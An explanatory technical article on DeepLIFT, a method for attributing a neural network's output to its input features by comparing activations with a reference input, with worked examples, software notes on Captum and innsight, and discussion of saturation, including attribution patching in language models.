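# DeepLIFT: explaining a neural network's output by comparing activations with a reference

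## Attribution, gradients and the reference input

DeepLIFT (Deep Learning Important FeaTures) is a method for explaining a single output of a neural network. The user supplies the input that produced the output and a reference input to compare it with. DeepLIFT takes the difference between the network's outputs on the two inputs and divides it among the input's features, such as the pixels of an image, the letters of a DNA sequence or the columns of a table. Each feature receives a signed number, called its attribution or contribution score, and the scores add up to the difference between the outputs.

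Avanti Shrikumar, Peyton Greenside, Anna Shcherbina and Anshul Kundaje, all at Stanford University, introduced DeepLIFT in *Not Just A Black Box* (2016). Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje revised the method in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, a paper for the 2017 International Conference on Machine Learning. The revision added the option of treating positive and negative effects separately. A note on the older paper now directs readers to the newer one.

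Analyzing DNA was a main use of DeepLIFT from the start. The human genome has millions of stretches, each a few hundred letters long, where proteins regulate genes by attaching to short patterns of letters. A network can learn to predict from the sequence alone which stretches have some measurable property. Biologists usually want the pattern more than the prediction, and to find it they need to know which letters the prediction relied on. Other fields have since adopted the method. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review of explanation methods for tissue images, includes it with advice on how to report its results.

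### Units and activations

A neural network is a large function that consists of many small ones, its units. A unit receives some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products together and adds a constant, the bias. The result is the unit's pre-activation:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

The unit then applies a fixed nonlinear function to z. The result is the unit's activation, which serves as an input to units in the next layer. Training sets the weights and biases. Attribution methods such as DeepLIFT run after training and don't change these values.

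Two nonlinear functions matter most here. The ReLU (rectified linear unit) is max(0, z), which is flat at zero for negative z and rises with slope 1 for positive z. The sigmoid is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1.

A unit with weights 3 and −4 and a bias of −1 has a pre-activation of 6 − 4 − 1 = 1 on the inputs (2, 1), so a ReLU gives 1 and a sigmoid gives about 0.73. On the inputs (2, 2), the pre-activation is −3, so the ReLU gives 0 and the sigmoid about 0.05.

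The sigmoid is nearly flat far from zero. Its value grows by about 0.00003 between z = 10 and z = 11. A unit in this flat region is saturated. A ReLU with a negative pre-activation is also saturated, because its output stays at exactly zero under any small change.

Nonlinear functions make attribution difficult. Without them, a stack of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum, and one could read each feature's contribution off its weight.

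### The gradient and two scores that use it

The gradient of an output with respect to a feature is the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. For the ReLU unit above, at (2, 1), the gradient is 3 for the first input and −4 for the second. At (2, 2), the unit is on its flat part, so both gradients are zero. In a deep network, backpropagation computes the gradient for every feature in a single backward pass. It starts at the output and works back layer by layer, multiplying slopes together by the chain rule.

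In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used the gradient to make an image called a saliency map. They started from a linear model, where the score for a class is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a bias, and the size of a pixel's weight is a fair measure of its importance. A deep network is far from linear, but near any one image a linear function approximates it, and that function's weights are the gradient. So they gave each pixel the absolute value of the score's derivative with respect to that pixel, and for colour images they took the largest such value across the colour channels.

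The maps contain useful information about where objects are. Simonyan and colleagues used them to draw boxes around objects in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, which allowed five guesses per image. Their network was trained only on image labels, and their entry had a top-5 error of 46.4 per cent. The winning entry, which had location data to train on, reached 29.9 per cent.

Raw saliency maps tend to be noisy, as the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) notes. They also discard the sign by taking absolute values, so evidence for a class and evidence against it look the same. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) left them out of the comparison of methods in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* for this reason.

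Gradient×input keeps the sign and multiplies the derivative by the feature's own value:

xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

Shrikumar and colleagues (2016) found that multiplying the gradient by the input improved saliency maps substantially. The product is a first-order estimate of how much setting a feature to zero would reduce the output. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, explain that a feature scores highly if it is present in the data and the network is sensitive to it.

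The products do not always add up to the output. For the unit above at (2, 1), they are 3 × 2 = 6 and −4 × 1 = −4, which sum to 2, but the output is 1. The difference is the bias of −1, which belongs to no feature. Montavon and colleagues show that the sum is exact for ReLU networks without biases, because doubling the input of such a network doubles its output. A recent survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, is therefore too strong in saying that the sum is exact only for linear functions. Without its bias, the unit above computes max(0, 3x₁ − 4x₂), which is still nonlinear, and its products at (2, 1) sum to exactly its output of 2.

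### Response and contribution

The gradient and the product measure different things, and neither is a refinement of the other. Montavon and colleagues give the example of a network that detects cars. The gradient indicates what would make the image more or less of a car, but most people who ask for an explanation want to know what makes it a car.

Ancona and colleagues have an example with money that shows how far apart the two can be. A linear model predicts a person's total capital in ten years, C, from two investments:

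C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂

Suppose the person puts 100,000 dollars into the first investment and 1,000 into the second. The gradients are 1.05 and 10. These are all anyone needs to decide where the next dollar should go, because an extra dollar in the second investment brings in about 9.5 times as much as an extra dollar in the first.

The first investment contributes 1.05 × 100,000 = 105,000 dollars to the final capital and the second contributes 10 × 1,000 = 10,000, for a total of 115,000. (The paper mistakenly prints 1,000 for the second product, but its total is right.) Although the second investment has the larger gradient, the first accounts for more than nine tenths of the money.

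Both calculations are correct, and the model is linear, so no bend or saturation is involved. The gradient leaves out the size of each investment. Montavon and colleagues consider a form of saliency that squares each derivative. The squares sum to the squared length of the gradient, which measures how steep the function is at that point. For the two investments this sum is about 101, which does not usefully account for any part of the 115,000 dollars. This is another sign that gradients do not divide up an output.

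Ancona and colleagues call response "local" attribution and contribution "global" attribution. The word "global" can mislead, because a global attribution still explains one output on one input. It refers to covering the whole distance from some starting point to that input, whereas the gradient covers an infinitesimal step. They hold that contribution is usually what people want from an explanation, and that response is the right quantity for tasks such as adversarial attacks, in which someone looks for the smallest change to an input that will disrupt the network's output. That division seems sensible, though response can also be more useful in ordinary cases. For example, a person refused a loan may care more about what to change than about what produced the refusal.

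### The reference input

The figure of 105,000 dollars is the first investment's contribution compared with investing nothing. Multiplying the gradient by x₁ implicitly makes this comparison, because x₁ is the same as x₁ − 0, but we could use a reference value other than zero.

A different reference gives a different answer. Suppose the person had always planned to put 95,000 dollars into the first investment and none into the second, and wants to know what departing from that plan achieved. The plan would have produced 99,750 dollars, which is 15,250 less than the actual outcome. The first investment contributes 1.05 × 5,000 = 5,250 dollars of that difference, and the second contributes 10 × 1,000 = 10,000. The ranking has reversed again, although the model and the investments are the same.

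A reference input, which many papers call the baseline, is the alternative input with which the actual input is compared. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, argue that attribution requires one. When people blame an outcome on a cause, they compare it, often without noticing, with what would have happened without the cause. For a network, someone has to choose the input that represents this absence. Sundararajan et al. propose a black image for object recognition.

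In DeepLIFT, the user chooses the reference input explicitly. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest in the 2017 paper that users ask themselves "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For images of white handwritten digits on black, they used all zeros because that is the background. For DNA, they mostly used the average frequencies of the four letters. They also point out that gradient×input always uses a reference of all zeros, whether or not zero is meaningful in the data.

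Once there is a reference input, one can run the network on it and record the value of every unit. These are the reference activations. The difference-from-reference of a unit, written with the Greek letter Δ, is its activation on the actual input minus its reference activation. The same notation serves for input features and for the output. If t is the output and x₁ to xₙ are the features, DeepLIFT requires contributions C that satisfy

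C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ = Δt

This property is called summation-to-delta, or completeness in other papers. If the contributions are meant to explain an output difference of 15,250, a total of 14,000 or 20,000 means something was left out or counted twice. Sundararajan and colleagues think the property matters most when people use the network's output as a quantity, as in a model that sets insurance premiums, and less when they only look at which label scored highest. They also recommend choosing a reference whose output is near zero, so that the contributions add up to roughly the output itself.

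Gradient×input can fail the requirement even in a network of one unit. With (0, 0) as the reference, the ReLU unit with weights 3 and −4 and bias −1 outputs max(0, −1) = 0 on the reference and 1 on (2, 1). The contributions should therefore sum to 1, but the gradient×input products sum to 6 − 4 = 2. This check takes one line of code, and the pathology review advises anyone who publishes DeepLIFT scores to run it, report the reference they used and try several other references.

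Shrikumar and colleagues raised two further objections to gradients, both of which are reasons to measure from a reference. A feature can have a gradient of zero even after moving the output far from its reference value, because the output no longer changes with the feature. The slope of a ReLU also jumps from 0 to 1 at its threshold, so a score that depends on the slope can jump when the input has barely changed.

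Summation-to-delta fixes the sum of the attributions but does not, in general, determine how to divide it among the features. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that any method meeting this requirement and two other modest ones must agree with gradient×input on linear functions. The division is less clear for a product of two features. Sarpong and Commey take f = x₁ · x₂ at the point (1, 1). Measured from (0, 0), the output has risen from 0 to 1, but raising either feature alone would have left it at 0. Shares of ½ and ½ add up correctly, but so do 1 and 0. Measured from (1, 0), only the second feature differs from its reference, so it receives the whole change. In a network with thousands of nonlinearities, the same problem arises at many units. DeepLIFT deals with it by fixing a rule for each kind of unit and applying the rules backwards from the output.

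## How DeepLIFT computes contributions

DeepLIFT's calculation runs in this order:

1. Run the network on the reference input and store every unit's pre-activation and activation.
2. Run the network on the actual input and store the same values.
3. Take every unit's difference-from-reference.
4. Start at the chosen output and go back through the layers to the features, working out how much of the output's difference belongs to each unit on the way.

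The first three steps need no theory, but the fourth needs a quantity to pass from layer to layer. DeepLIFT uses a multiplier for this, where backpropagation uses a derivative.

### Multipliers and their chain rule

Take a unit or feature x that affects a later unit t, either directly or through other units. If C(x→t) is the contribution of x to Δt, the multiplier is

m(x→t) = C(x→t) / Δx

A feature's multiplier is the change in t that DeepLIFT assigns to x per unit of change in x. The derivative is the equivalent for an infinitesimal change. Multiplying the multiplier by Δx gives the feature's contribution.

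Now suppose that features xᵢ feed hidden units hⱼ, which feed an output y. The chain rule for multipliers is

m(xᵢ→y) = Σⱼ m(xᵢ→hⱼ) · m(hⱼ→y)

To get the multiplier from a feature to the output, DeepLIFT multiplies the multipliers along each route between them and adds up the products. The chain rule of calculus has the same form, but it is a theorem that follows from the definition of a derivative. A multiplier between distant units has no value until someone chooses how to divide the credit, so Shrikumar and colleagues adopt the chain rule as a definition and prove that it is consistent with summation-to-delta.

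The proof is short. Assume that the property holds across each layer separately:

Σᵢ m(xᵢ→hⱼ) · Δxᵢ = Δhⱼ for every hidden unit hⱼ

Σⱼ m(hⱼ→y) · Δhⱼ = Δy

Then add up the contributions of all the features, substitute the chain rule and change the order of the sums:

Σᵢ m(xᵢ→y) · Δxᵢ = Σᵢ Σⱼ m(xᵢ→hⱼ) · m(hⱼ→y) · Δxᵢ

= Σⱼ m(hⱼ→y) · [Σᵢ m(xᵢ→hⱼ) · Δxᵢ]

= Σⱼ m(hⱼ→y) · Δhⱼ

= Δy

The same argument applies to a deeper network, one layer at a time. A new kind of unit therefore only needs a rule that makes its inputs' contributions add up to the difference between its output and its reference output. The contributions for the whole network will then add up in the same way.

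In their 2016 paper, Shrikumar and colleagues reached the chain rule from a different starting point, a principle of inheritance:

C(x→t) = Σⱼ [C(x→hⱼ) / Δhⱼ] · C(hⱼ→t)

If x accounts for 30 per cent of the change in a hidden unit hⱼ, DeepLIFT credits x with 30 per cent of that unit's contribution to t. Replacing each contribution with a multiplier times a difference turns this rule into the chain rule. The two forms are mathematically equivalent, but the first divides by Δhⱼ, which can be tiny or zero even when the unit's inputs have changed a great deal, because their effects may cancel. Multipliers avoid this division, so the algorithm propagates them backwards and converts them to contributions only at the end.

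### The linear rule and the Rescale rule

DeepLIFT handles a unit in two parts, the weighted sum that produces the pre-activation and the nonlinear function that follows.

For the weighted sum, write down the pre-activation on the actual input and on the reference input, with a superscript 0 for reference values:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

z⁰ = w₁x₁⁰ + w₂x₂⁰ + … + b

Subtracting the second line from the first removes the bias:

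Δz = w₁Δx₁ + w₂Δx₂ + …

The terms on the right add up to Δz, so DeepLIFT takes each as a contribution. The multiplier of xᵢ is then its weight, wᵢ. This is the linear rule, and it also covers convolutional layers, which are weighted sums that reuse the same weights at many positions.

The nonlinear function f has a single input, z, and a single output, h = f(z). With only one contributor, summation-to-delta leaves no freedom at all. The contribution of z must be the whole of Δh, and the multiplier must be

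m(z→h) = Δh / Δz = [f(z) − f(z⁰)] / (z − z⁰)

This is the Rescale rule. Its multiplier is the slope of the line joining the reference point and the actual point on the curve of f. For a ReLU, the slope is the fraction of the distance between z⁰ and z that lies above zero. It is 1 if both values are positive, 0 if both are negative, and between 0 and 1 if they have opposite signs.

The Rescale rule scales all the terms in Δz by the same factor, which is a choice even though the formula makes it look necessary. As a result, an input that pushed z up and an input that pushed it down get the same multiplier apart from their weights. The alternative RevealCancel rule does not make this assumption.

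The ratio Δh/Δz becomes 0/0 when z equals z⁰. As z approaches z⁰, the ratio approaches the derivative of f at z⁰, if that derivative exists, so Shrikumar and colleagues use the derivative when Δz is very small.

### A worked network

The following network has two features, two ReLU units and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1)

h₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + x₂ + 2)

y = 2h₁ − h₂

The reference input is (0, 0) and the actual input is (2, 1). The two forward runs give these values, where z₁ and z₂ are the pre-activations:

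| Quantity | On the reference (0, 0) | On the input (2, 1) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | −1 | 3 | 4 |
| h₁ | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| z₂ | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| h₂ | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| y | −2 | 5 | 7 |

The contributions therefore have to sum to 7.

The backward pass starts at y. By the linear rule, the multipliers of h₁ and h₂ are their weights, 2 and −1. By the Rescale rule, the multiplier across the first ReLU is 3/4 = 0.75, and across the second it is −1/−1 = 1. The chain rule then gives the multipliers from the pre-activations to the output:

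m(z₁→y) = 0.75 × 2 = 1.5

m(z₂→y) = 1 × (−1) = −1

Each feature reaches the output by two routes, one through each hidden unit:

m(x₁→y) = 1 × 1.5 + (−1) × (−1) = 2.5

m(x₂→y) = 2 × 1.5 + 1 × (−1) = 2

Multiplying by the feature differences, 2 and 1, gives contributions of 5 for x₁ and 2 for x₂, which sum to the output difference of 7.

Each of these numbers is the sum of an input's contributions through the two hidden units. x₁ contributes 3 through the first unit and 2 through the second. The second contribution is positive because x₁ lowers h₂, which has a negative weight in the output. x₂ contributes 3 through the first unit and −1 through the second.

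The backward pass can also stop at the hidden layer, where h₁ contributes 2 × 3 = 6 and h₂ contributes −1 × −1 = 1, which again makes 7. Each layer accounts for the whole difference, so adding the features' contributions to the hidden units' contributions would count that difference twice. For some computer vision tasks, scores for a higher convolutional layer give better results than scores for pixels, according to the documentation of kundajelab's *DeepLIFT*, the original authors' software package.

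Gradient×input gives a different answer for the same network. Both ReLUs are active at (2, 1), so near that point the network computes

y = 2(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) − (−x₁ + x₂ + 2) = 3x₁ + 3x₂ − 4

Both gradients are 3, so the products are 3 × 2 = 6 and 3 × 1 = 3. They sum to 9, while the output is 5. The difference of −4 comes entirely from the biases. The first unit's bias of −1 enters the output with weight 2, which adds −2, and the second unit's bias of 2 enters with weight −1, which adds another −2.

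The sum of 9 is also 2 more than the change of 7 that DeepLIFT accounts for. Between the reference and the input, z₁ rises from −1 to 3, but h₁ doesn't change until z₁ passes zero, so h₁ rises by only 3. The gradient at the input is 1, and multiplying it by the full change in z₁ gives a rise of 4 in h₁. The output weight of 2 then doubles this error of 1.

DeepLIFT doesn't assign contributions to biases, but biases still affect the result. The multiplier of 0.75 depends on where the ReLU's threshold lies between the reference and the input, and the bias sets that position. If the bias were 0 instead of −1, the multiplier would be 1, the contributions would be 6 and 3, and the output would rise from −2 to 7.

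The input (1, 1) shows why DeepLIFT needs the derivative when a difference is zero. The two features cancel inside the second unit, since −1 + 1 = 0, so z₂ is 2 on both inputs and the ratio is 0/0. Using the derivative, which is 1, gives contributions of 7/3 and 5/3, which sum to the correct Δy of 4. Setting the undefined multiplier to 0 would give 4/3 and 8/3, which also sum to 4 but make the second feature's contribution the larger one. The derivative is the better choice because it matches the ratio at neighbouring inputs such as (1.01, 1), where the ratio is exactly 1.

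### Which output to explain

A classifier usually ends in a sigmoid or a softmax, which turns several scores into probabilities that sum to 1. Shrikumar and colleagues recommend explaining the logit, which is the input to the sigmoid or softmax, rather than the probability.

The 2016 DeepLIFT paper gives a simple example in which the logit is x₁ + x₂ and a sigmoid turns it into a probability. Both features have a reference value of zero, so the reference probability is 0.5. If x₁ = 100 and x₂ = 0, the probability is practically 1, and x₁ receives the whole increase of 0.5. If both features are 100, the probability is still practically 1, so each receives 0.25. The contribution of x₁ to the probability has halved, although its value and weight are the same. Its contribution to the logit is 100 in both cases.

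For a network with a sigmoid output, the choice between explaining the probability and explaining the sigmoid's input matters most when comparing scores across many inputs, because a probability can never change by more than 1, however much evidence there is. For a single input, the choice changes only the scale of the contributions, because the sigmoid comes last and its multiplier is a common factor in all of them.

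### DeepLIFT as modified backpropagation

Ancona and colleagues noticed that the Rescale version of DeepLIFT needs almost no machinery beyond what a neural network library already has. In ordinary backpropagation, the derivative of the output with respect to a feature is a sum over all paths between them. Each path contributes the product of its weights and of the derivatives f′(z) at the nonlinear units it crosses. They replace f′(z) with another function g(z) and leave the rest alone. For DeepLIFT, the replacement is

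g(z) = [f(z) − f(z⁰)] / (z − z⁰)

The contribution of feature i is then (xᵢ − xᵢ⁰) times the modified derivative. In the worked network, the only number we change is the slope of the first ReLU, which becomes 0.75 instead of 1, so the backward pass returns 2.5 and 2 instead of 3 and 3.

The proof compares the two procedures part by part. Their chain rules have the same form, and the multiplier of a weighted sum is its weight, which is also its derivative. The multiplier differs from the derivative only for nonlinear functions, and for those g is the Rescale multiplier by definition. The equivalence holds for fully connected and convolutional layers, and for recurrent layers that do not multiply activations together, since products require separate rules.

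Libraries such as TensorFlow and PyTorch let programmers override the derivative of an operation, so they can implement DeepLIFT without rebuilding the network or writing a new backward pass. Ancona and colleagues give a five-line TensorFlow override for a related method. DeepLIFT needs slightly more code because its override also needs access to the reference values.

DeepLIFT also takes little computation. Explaining one output with one reference takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many features the input has. *Tutorial A3* of tangermeme, a genomics software package, describes the alternative of changing each letter of a DNA sequence in turn and measuring the effect on the prediction. With three possible substitutions at each position, the tutorial's sequence of 2,000 letters would need 6,000 forward passes, while DeepLIFT with 20 references needs the equivalent of 40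 forward passes and 20 backward ones. This advantage shrinks when the user wants to explain many outputs, because each one requires its own backward pass.

### Software in 2026

Captum, Meta's open-source library for PyTorch models, closely follows the formulation of Ancona and colleagues. It joins the input and the reference input into one batch, so a single forward pass produces both sets of activations. Functions attached to the nonlinear layers store these values and, on the backward pass, replace each derivative with the difference in output divided by the difference in input.

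If the difference in input is below a threshold, the ordinary derivative is kept. The default threshold is 10⁻¹⁰, and Captum's *DeepLift* documentation page advises users to adjust it to their model's numerical precision. This default is very small for 32-bit numbers, which lie roughly 10⁻⁷ apart around 1, so for pre-activations of that size only the difference between exactly equal values falls below it. A difference made up of rounding error exceeds the threshold and can produce an unreliable slope. This does little harm if the unit's inputs barely changed, but it can distort the scores if large changes in those inputs cancelled each other out.

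Captum also uses a reference input of all zeros by default. It computes contributions to whatever the model returns, and the example in its documentation is an image classifier that returns probabilities. A user who wants to follow the advice about logits must have the model return logits instead.

Captum returns the multipliers when its multiply_by_inputs option is switched off. For the worked network, these would be 2.5 and 2. The documentation calls this result "local attribution", which is misleading because the multipliers still depend on the reference and differ from the gradients at (2, 1), which are 3 and 3.

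Captum supports only the Rescale rule. Its documentation says that a later release will add RevealCancel, but the introductory page for version 0.9.0, *Model Interpretability for PyTorch*, still lists only Rescale. The obstacle is probably technical, since kundajelab's documentation explains that RevealCancel is hard to implement by overriding gradients and that DeepExplain and DeepSHAP, two other packages that use this approach, also lack it.

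The original package has both rules, plus a mixed setting for genomics that uses RevealCancel in fully connected layers and Rescale in convolutional ones. The package is difficult to use now because it is old. Its developers tested it with Keras 2.2.4 and TensorFlow 1.14, and it handles only a short list of layer types. The last release listed on piwheels' *deeplift* page is dated 11 November 2020. When Ecosyste.ms' *deeplift* page last recorded the project, it had 43 open issues and had received no new code for about four years. The developers refer users with unsupported networks to Captum, DeepExplain or DeepSHAP.

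The innsight package implements DeepLIFT in the programming language R. Koenen and Wright (2023), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, present it as the first R package for feature attribution in neural networks. It accepts models from three R libraries, or a plain list of layers, and builds its own copy of the network. According to the manual page *Deep learning important features (DeepLift)*, users can choose between Rescale, which is the default, and RevealCancel. By default, the package also leaves out the last activation function, in line with the advice about logits, and uses a reference of zeros, as Captum does.

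In 2026, the Rescale rule is readily available, but RevealCancel takes extra work. To use RevealCancel on a PyTorch model in Python, users have to convert the model for the old package, rebuild it for innsight or implement the rule themselves. Many papers that report "DeepLIFT" scores probably used Rescale for this reason, so readers should check which rule a paper used.

### Checking the sum

Captum can optionally return the difference between the sum of the contributions and Δy as the "convergence delta". The name comes from methods that approximate an integral and become more accurate with more steps. DeepLIFT has no such steps, so a large difference points to an error.

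The discrepancy is rarely exactly zero, because computers round numbers. The tangermeme tutorial explains one output of a genomics network using 20 references. The 20 discrepancies range from about 2 × 10⁻⁷ to 1 × 10⁻⁶ on an ordinary processor, and from about 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁴ on a graphics processor. The tutorial then deliberately disables the Rescale rule, leaving every ReLU with its ordinary derivative, and the discrepancies rise to between 1.8 and 12.1. Using the ordinary derivative in the worked network gives 9 instead of 7.

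Whether a discrepancy matters depends on the size of the output. A discrepancy of 10⁻⁴ is harmless if the predictions are above 0.1, but even 10⁻⁵ is a serious error if the predictions are around 10⁻⁵. The tutorial recommends repeating a few suspicious cases on a CPU. If the discrepancy drops sharply there, rounding caused it.

When the discrepancy is real, the cause is usually an operation that the software has treated as linear. tangermeme treats any layer type it does not recognise this way. Captum had a similar gap because its functions attach to layers declared as separate objects, so it missed a ReLU written as a plain function call. As of June 2026, the source code in Captum's documentation also intercepts many such calls. Captum stops with an error if a network uses one ReLU object in two places, because the stored values for the two places collide. Dropout, a training technique that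 switches off random units, also breaks the calculation if it is still on.

The Rescale rule applies only to functions of one input, so it does not cover max-pooling units, which output the largest of several inputs. Suppose a unit pools two values that are (3, 1) on the reference and (2, 5) on the actual input. The maximum rises from 3 to 5, a difference of 2. The ordinary gradient gives the second value a multiplier of 1, and since that value rose by 4, its contribution is 4, twice what it should be.

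Captum corrects this by comparing the two maxima. If the maximum rose, it assigns the whole rise to the value that is largest on the actual input, so here the second value receives 2. If the maximum fell, it assigns the whole fall to the value that was largest on the reference. Ancona and colleagues kept the ordinary gradient for pooling, as the original package did at the time. The default in innsight can also produce contributions with the wrong sum, but an option spreads the contribution evenly over the pooled values. The problem disappears when all the pooled values are equal on the reference, because the maximum then changes by the same amount as the value that is largest on the actual input. According to kundajelab's documentation, the problem has not caused noticeable trouble in practice.

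Scores can have the correct sum and still be divided incorrectly among the inputs, as with the scores of 4/3 and 8/3 at (1, 1) in the worked network. Captum's introductory example has a different limit, which is that it can't distinguish DeepLIFT from gradient×input. For one input to its small ReLU network, DeepLIFT gives scores of −0.5922, −1.5497 and −1.0067 with a discrepancy of zero, and integrated gradients gives the same scores to four decimal places. Gradient×input would give these scores too, because the hidden units have no biases and the reference is all zeros. A better test of an implementation uses a network like the worked one, in which at least one unit crosses its threshold between the reference and the input.

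## Contributions where the gradient is zero

In their 2017 paper, Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate saturation with a network of two features, i₁ and i₂, and a single ReLU:

h = ReLU(1 − i₁ − i₂)

y = 1 − h

When both features are 0, h is 1 and y is 0. Raising either feature lowers h and raises y until the features add up to 1. Beyond that point, h stays at 0 and y stays at 1. If the features can only be 0 or 1, the network computes a logical OR.

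The output is 0 at the reference input (0, 0) and 1 at the actual input (1, 1). The two features have identical roles in the formula, so one would expect them to share the credit for the increase.

The pre-activation at (1, 1) is −1, where the ReLU is flat. The derivative of y with respect to each feature is therefore zero, and so is each feature's gradient×input score.

A larger step does not necessarily help. Suppose we set i₁ back to 0, leave i₂ at 1 and run the network again. The pre-activation is now 0, h is still 0 and y is still 1. Resetting i₂ alone has the same result, so changing one feature at a time also gives both features a score of zero. The output falls only if we reset both features together.

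*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) compares this kind of failure to Judea Pearl's firing squad example. Two soldiers shoot a prisoner, and either shot alone would be fatal. The prisoner still dies if only one soldier is stopped, so testing the soldiers one at a time makes it seem that neither caused the death.

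Redundancy makes the one-at-a-time method fail. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example without redundancy, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which is the same network with a single feature x in place of the sum i₁ + i₂. The output is 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 2, so resetting x from 2 to 0 lowers the output even though the gradient at 2 is zero.

### The slope across the flat region

For DeepLIFT, the pre-activation z falls from 1 on the reference to −1 on the input, and h falls from 1 to 0. The Rescale multiplier of the ReLU is therefore −1/−2 = 0.5. The weights on either side of it are both −1, so for each feature

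m(i→y) = (−1) × 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5

Each feature has risen by 1, so each contributes 0.5, and the contributions sum to the output difference of 1.

Ordinary backpropagation multiplies the same three factors, except that the middle one is 0. The 2017 paper misplaces this zero when it introduces the Rescale rule. It gives the multiplier from h to y as −1 "even though" dy/dh = 0, but y = 1 − h, so dy/dh is −1 everywhere. The zero derivative is that of h with respect to the inputs, which the paper describes correctly in its review of earlier methods. This error doesn't affect the contributions.

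The method works because the slope between two points is nonzero whenever the unit's output differs between them, even if the curve is flat at one end. Sundararajan and colleagues describe this as a "large, discrete step" that avoids flat regions. This description slightly overstates what a large step achieves, since resetting i₁ from 1 to 0 is also a large step but ends inside the flat region. DeepLIFT's comparison succeeds here because it changes both features at once and ends where the ReLU is active.

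DeepLIFT can assign a contribution to a unit that outputs zero. In an example from the 2016 paper by Shrikumar and colleagues, a ReLU outputs 2 on the reference and 0 on the input (−1, −1), and the network's output drops from 0.5 to 0.1. The gradients for both inputs are zero, but DeepLIFT divides the drop of 0.4 between them, with contributions of about −0.13 and −0.27. Shrikumar and colleagues expected this to be useful in recurrent networks, whose memory cells use sigmoid and tanh gates. A gate that is almost fully open or shut has a gradient near zero, although its position may matter a great deal.

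### The same failure inside language models

This problem also arises in attribution patching, a fast way to estimate which internal components of a language model matter for a behaviour. The method runs the model on a prompt and a reference prompt, then multiplies the difference in each component's activation by the gradient on the actual prompt. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found that it misses important components when a pre-activation lies in a flat region on the actual prompt but not on the reference prompt. In that case, the derivative is zero but the Rescale slope is not.

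Many of the misses in Pythia-12B, an open language model, involved attention, the mechanism that sets how much each position in a text draws on the others. Attention uses a softmax, which also saturates. To fix this, Kramár and colleagues compute the actual change in the attention weights and use the gradient only for the rest of the network. This takes less compute than two extra forward passes and removed many of the misses.

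Edin and colleagues describe a similar redundancy in attention to that in the OR network. If two positions hold the same information and the model's attention to one drops, the softmax shifts the weight to the other and the output hardly changes. They prove that the gradient with respect to each attention score then becomes small, even though lowering both scores would change the output.

Correcting for one nonlinearity may not be enough. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) traced most of the error in attribution patching to the network downstream of a component. Across three model families, the curvature of that whole downstream path was between 2 and 66 times the component's own curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated. The paper corrects the estimate with a second-derivative term for the whole path. In the OR network, a single correction would add nothing because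 the second derivatives at (1, 1) are also zero. The paper's analysis also assumes smooth functions, and a ReLU is not smooth. Its multi-step version also takes derivatives at points on the way to the reference, some of which would lie outside the flat region. DeepLIFT needs no intermediate points because it assigns a finite slope to every nonlinear unit on the path, although a nonzero slope doesn't guarantee that it divides the credit well.

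### A reference inside the flat region

All of this depends on where the reference lies. The table keeps the input at (1, 1) and moves the reference for i₁ from 0 to 1:

| Reference | Reference output | ReLU multiplier | Contribution of i₁ | Contribution of i₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| (0.9, 0) | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

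With (1, 0) as the reference, h is 0 at both the input and the reference, so its multiplier is 0 and DeepLIFT gives the same scores as the gradient. DeepLIFT assigns nonzero contributions through a saturated unit only if the reference lies outside the flat region, and these contributions shrink gradually as the reference approaches that region.

Zero seems to be the only contribution i₂ could receive in the last row, given the comparison with the reference. The output did not change, so summation-to-delta requires the contributions to sum to zero. Since i₁ did not change either, any method that also gives nothing to unchanged features must give i₂ zero. This doesn't violate Sensitivity(a), Sundararajan and colleagues' test for this kind of failure, which requires a nonzero score only when a single feature differs from the reference and the output differs as well.

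People can misread a score of zero as meaning that the network ignores an input. Suppose i₁ and i₂ are two symptoms, either of which is enough for a diagnosis, and the reference is a patient who already has the first. Adding the second doesn't change the diagnosis, so its score of zero is correct, even though the network would use it if the first were absent. A user who wants to know what the network relies on needs a reference patient with neither symptom.

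Shrikumar and colleagues also give a practical argument for zeros of this kind in the 2017 paper. In a network that reads DNA, many early units detect particular patterns. The input to a detector that does not fire may be noise, and passing credit back through it would scatter meaningless scores along the sequence. This is consistent with their earlier point about silent units, because DeepLIFT passes nothing back through a unit that is silent on both the reference and the actual input, but does pass credit back through one that is active on the reference and silent on the actual input.

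A contribution of zero is harder to defend when one feature has replaced another. With (1.2, 0) as the reference and (0, 1.2) as the input, the pre-activation is −0.2 and the output y is 1 in both cases, and the Rescale rule gives both features zero. But y now depends entirely on i₂ and would fall to 0 without it. Contributions of −0.5 for i₁ and 0.5 for i₂ would also sum to zero, but would reflect the replacement. The RevealCancel rule produces exactly these scores because it treats changes that raise a unit's input separately from those that lower it.

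### Saturation at the output

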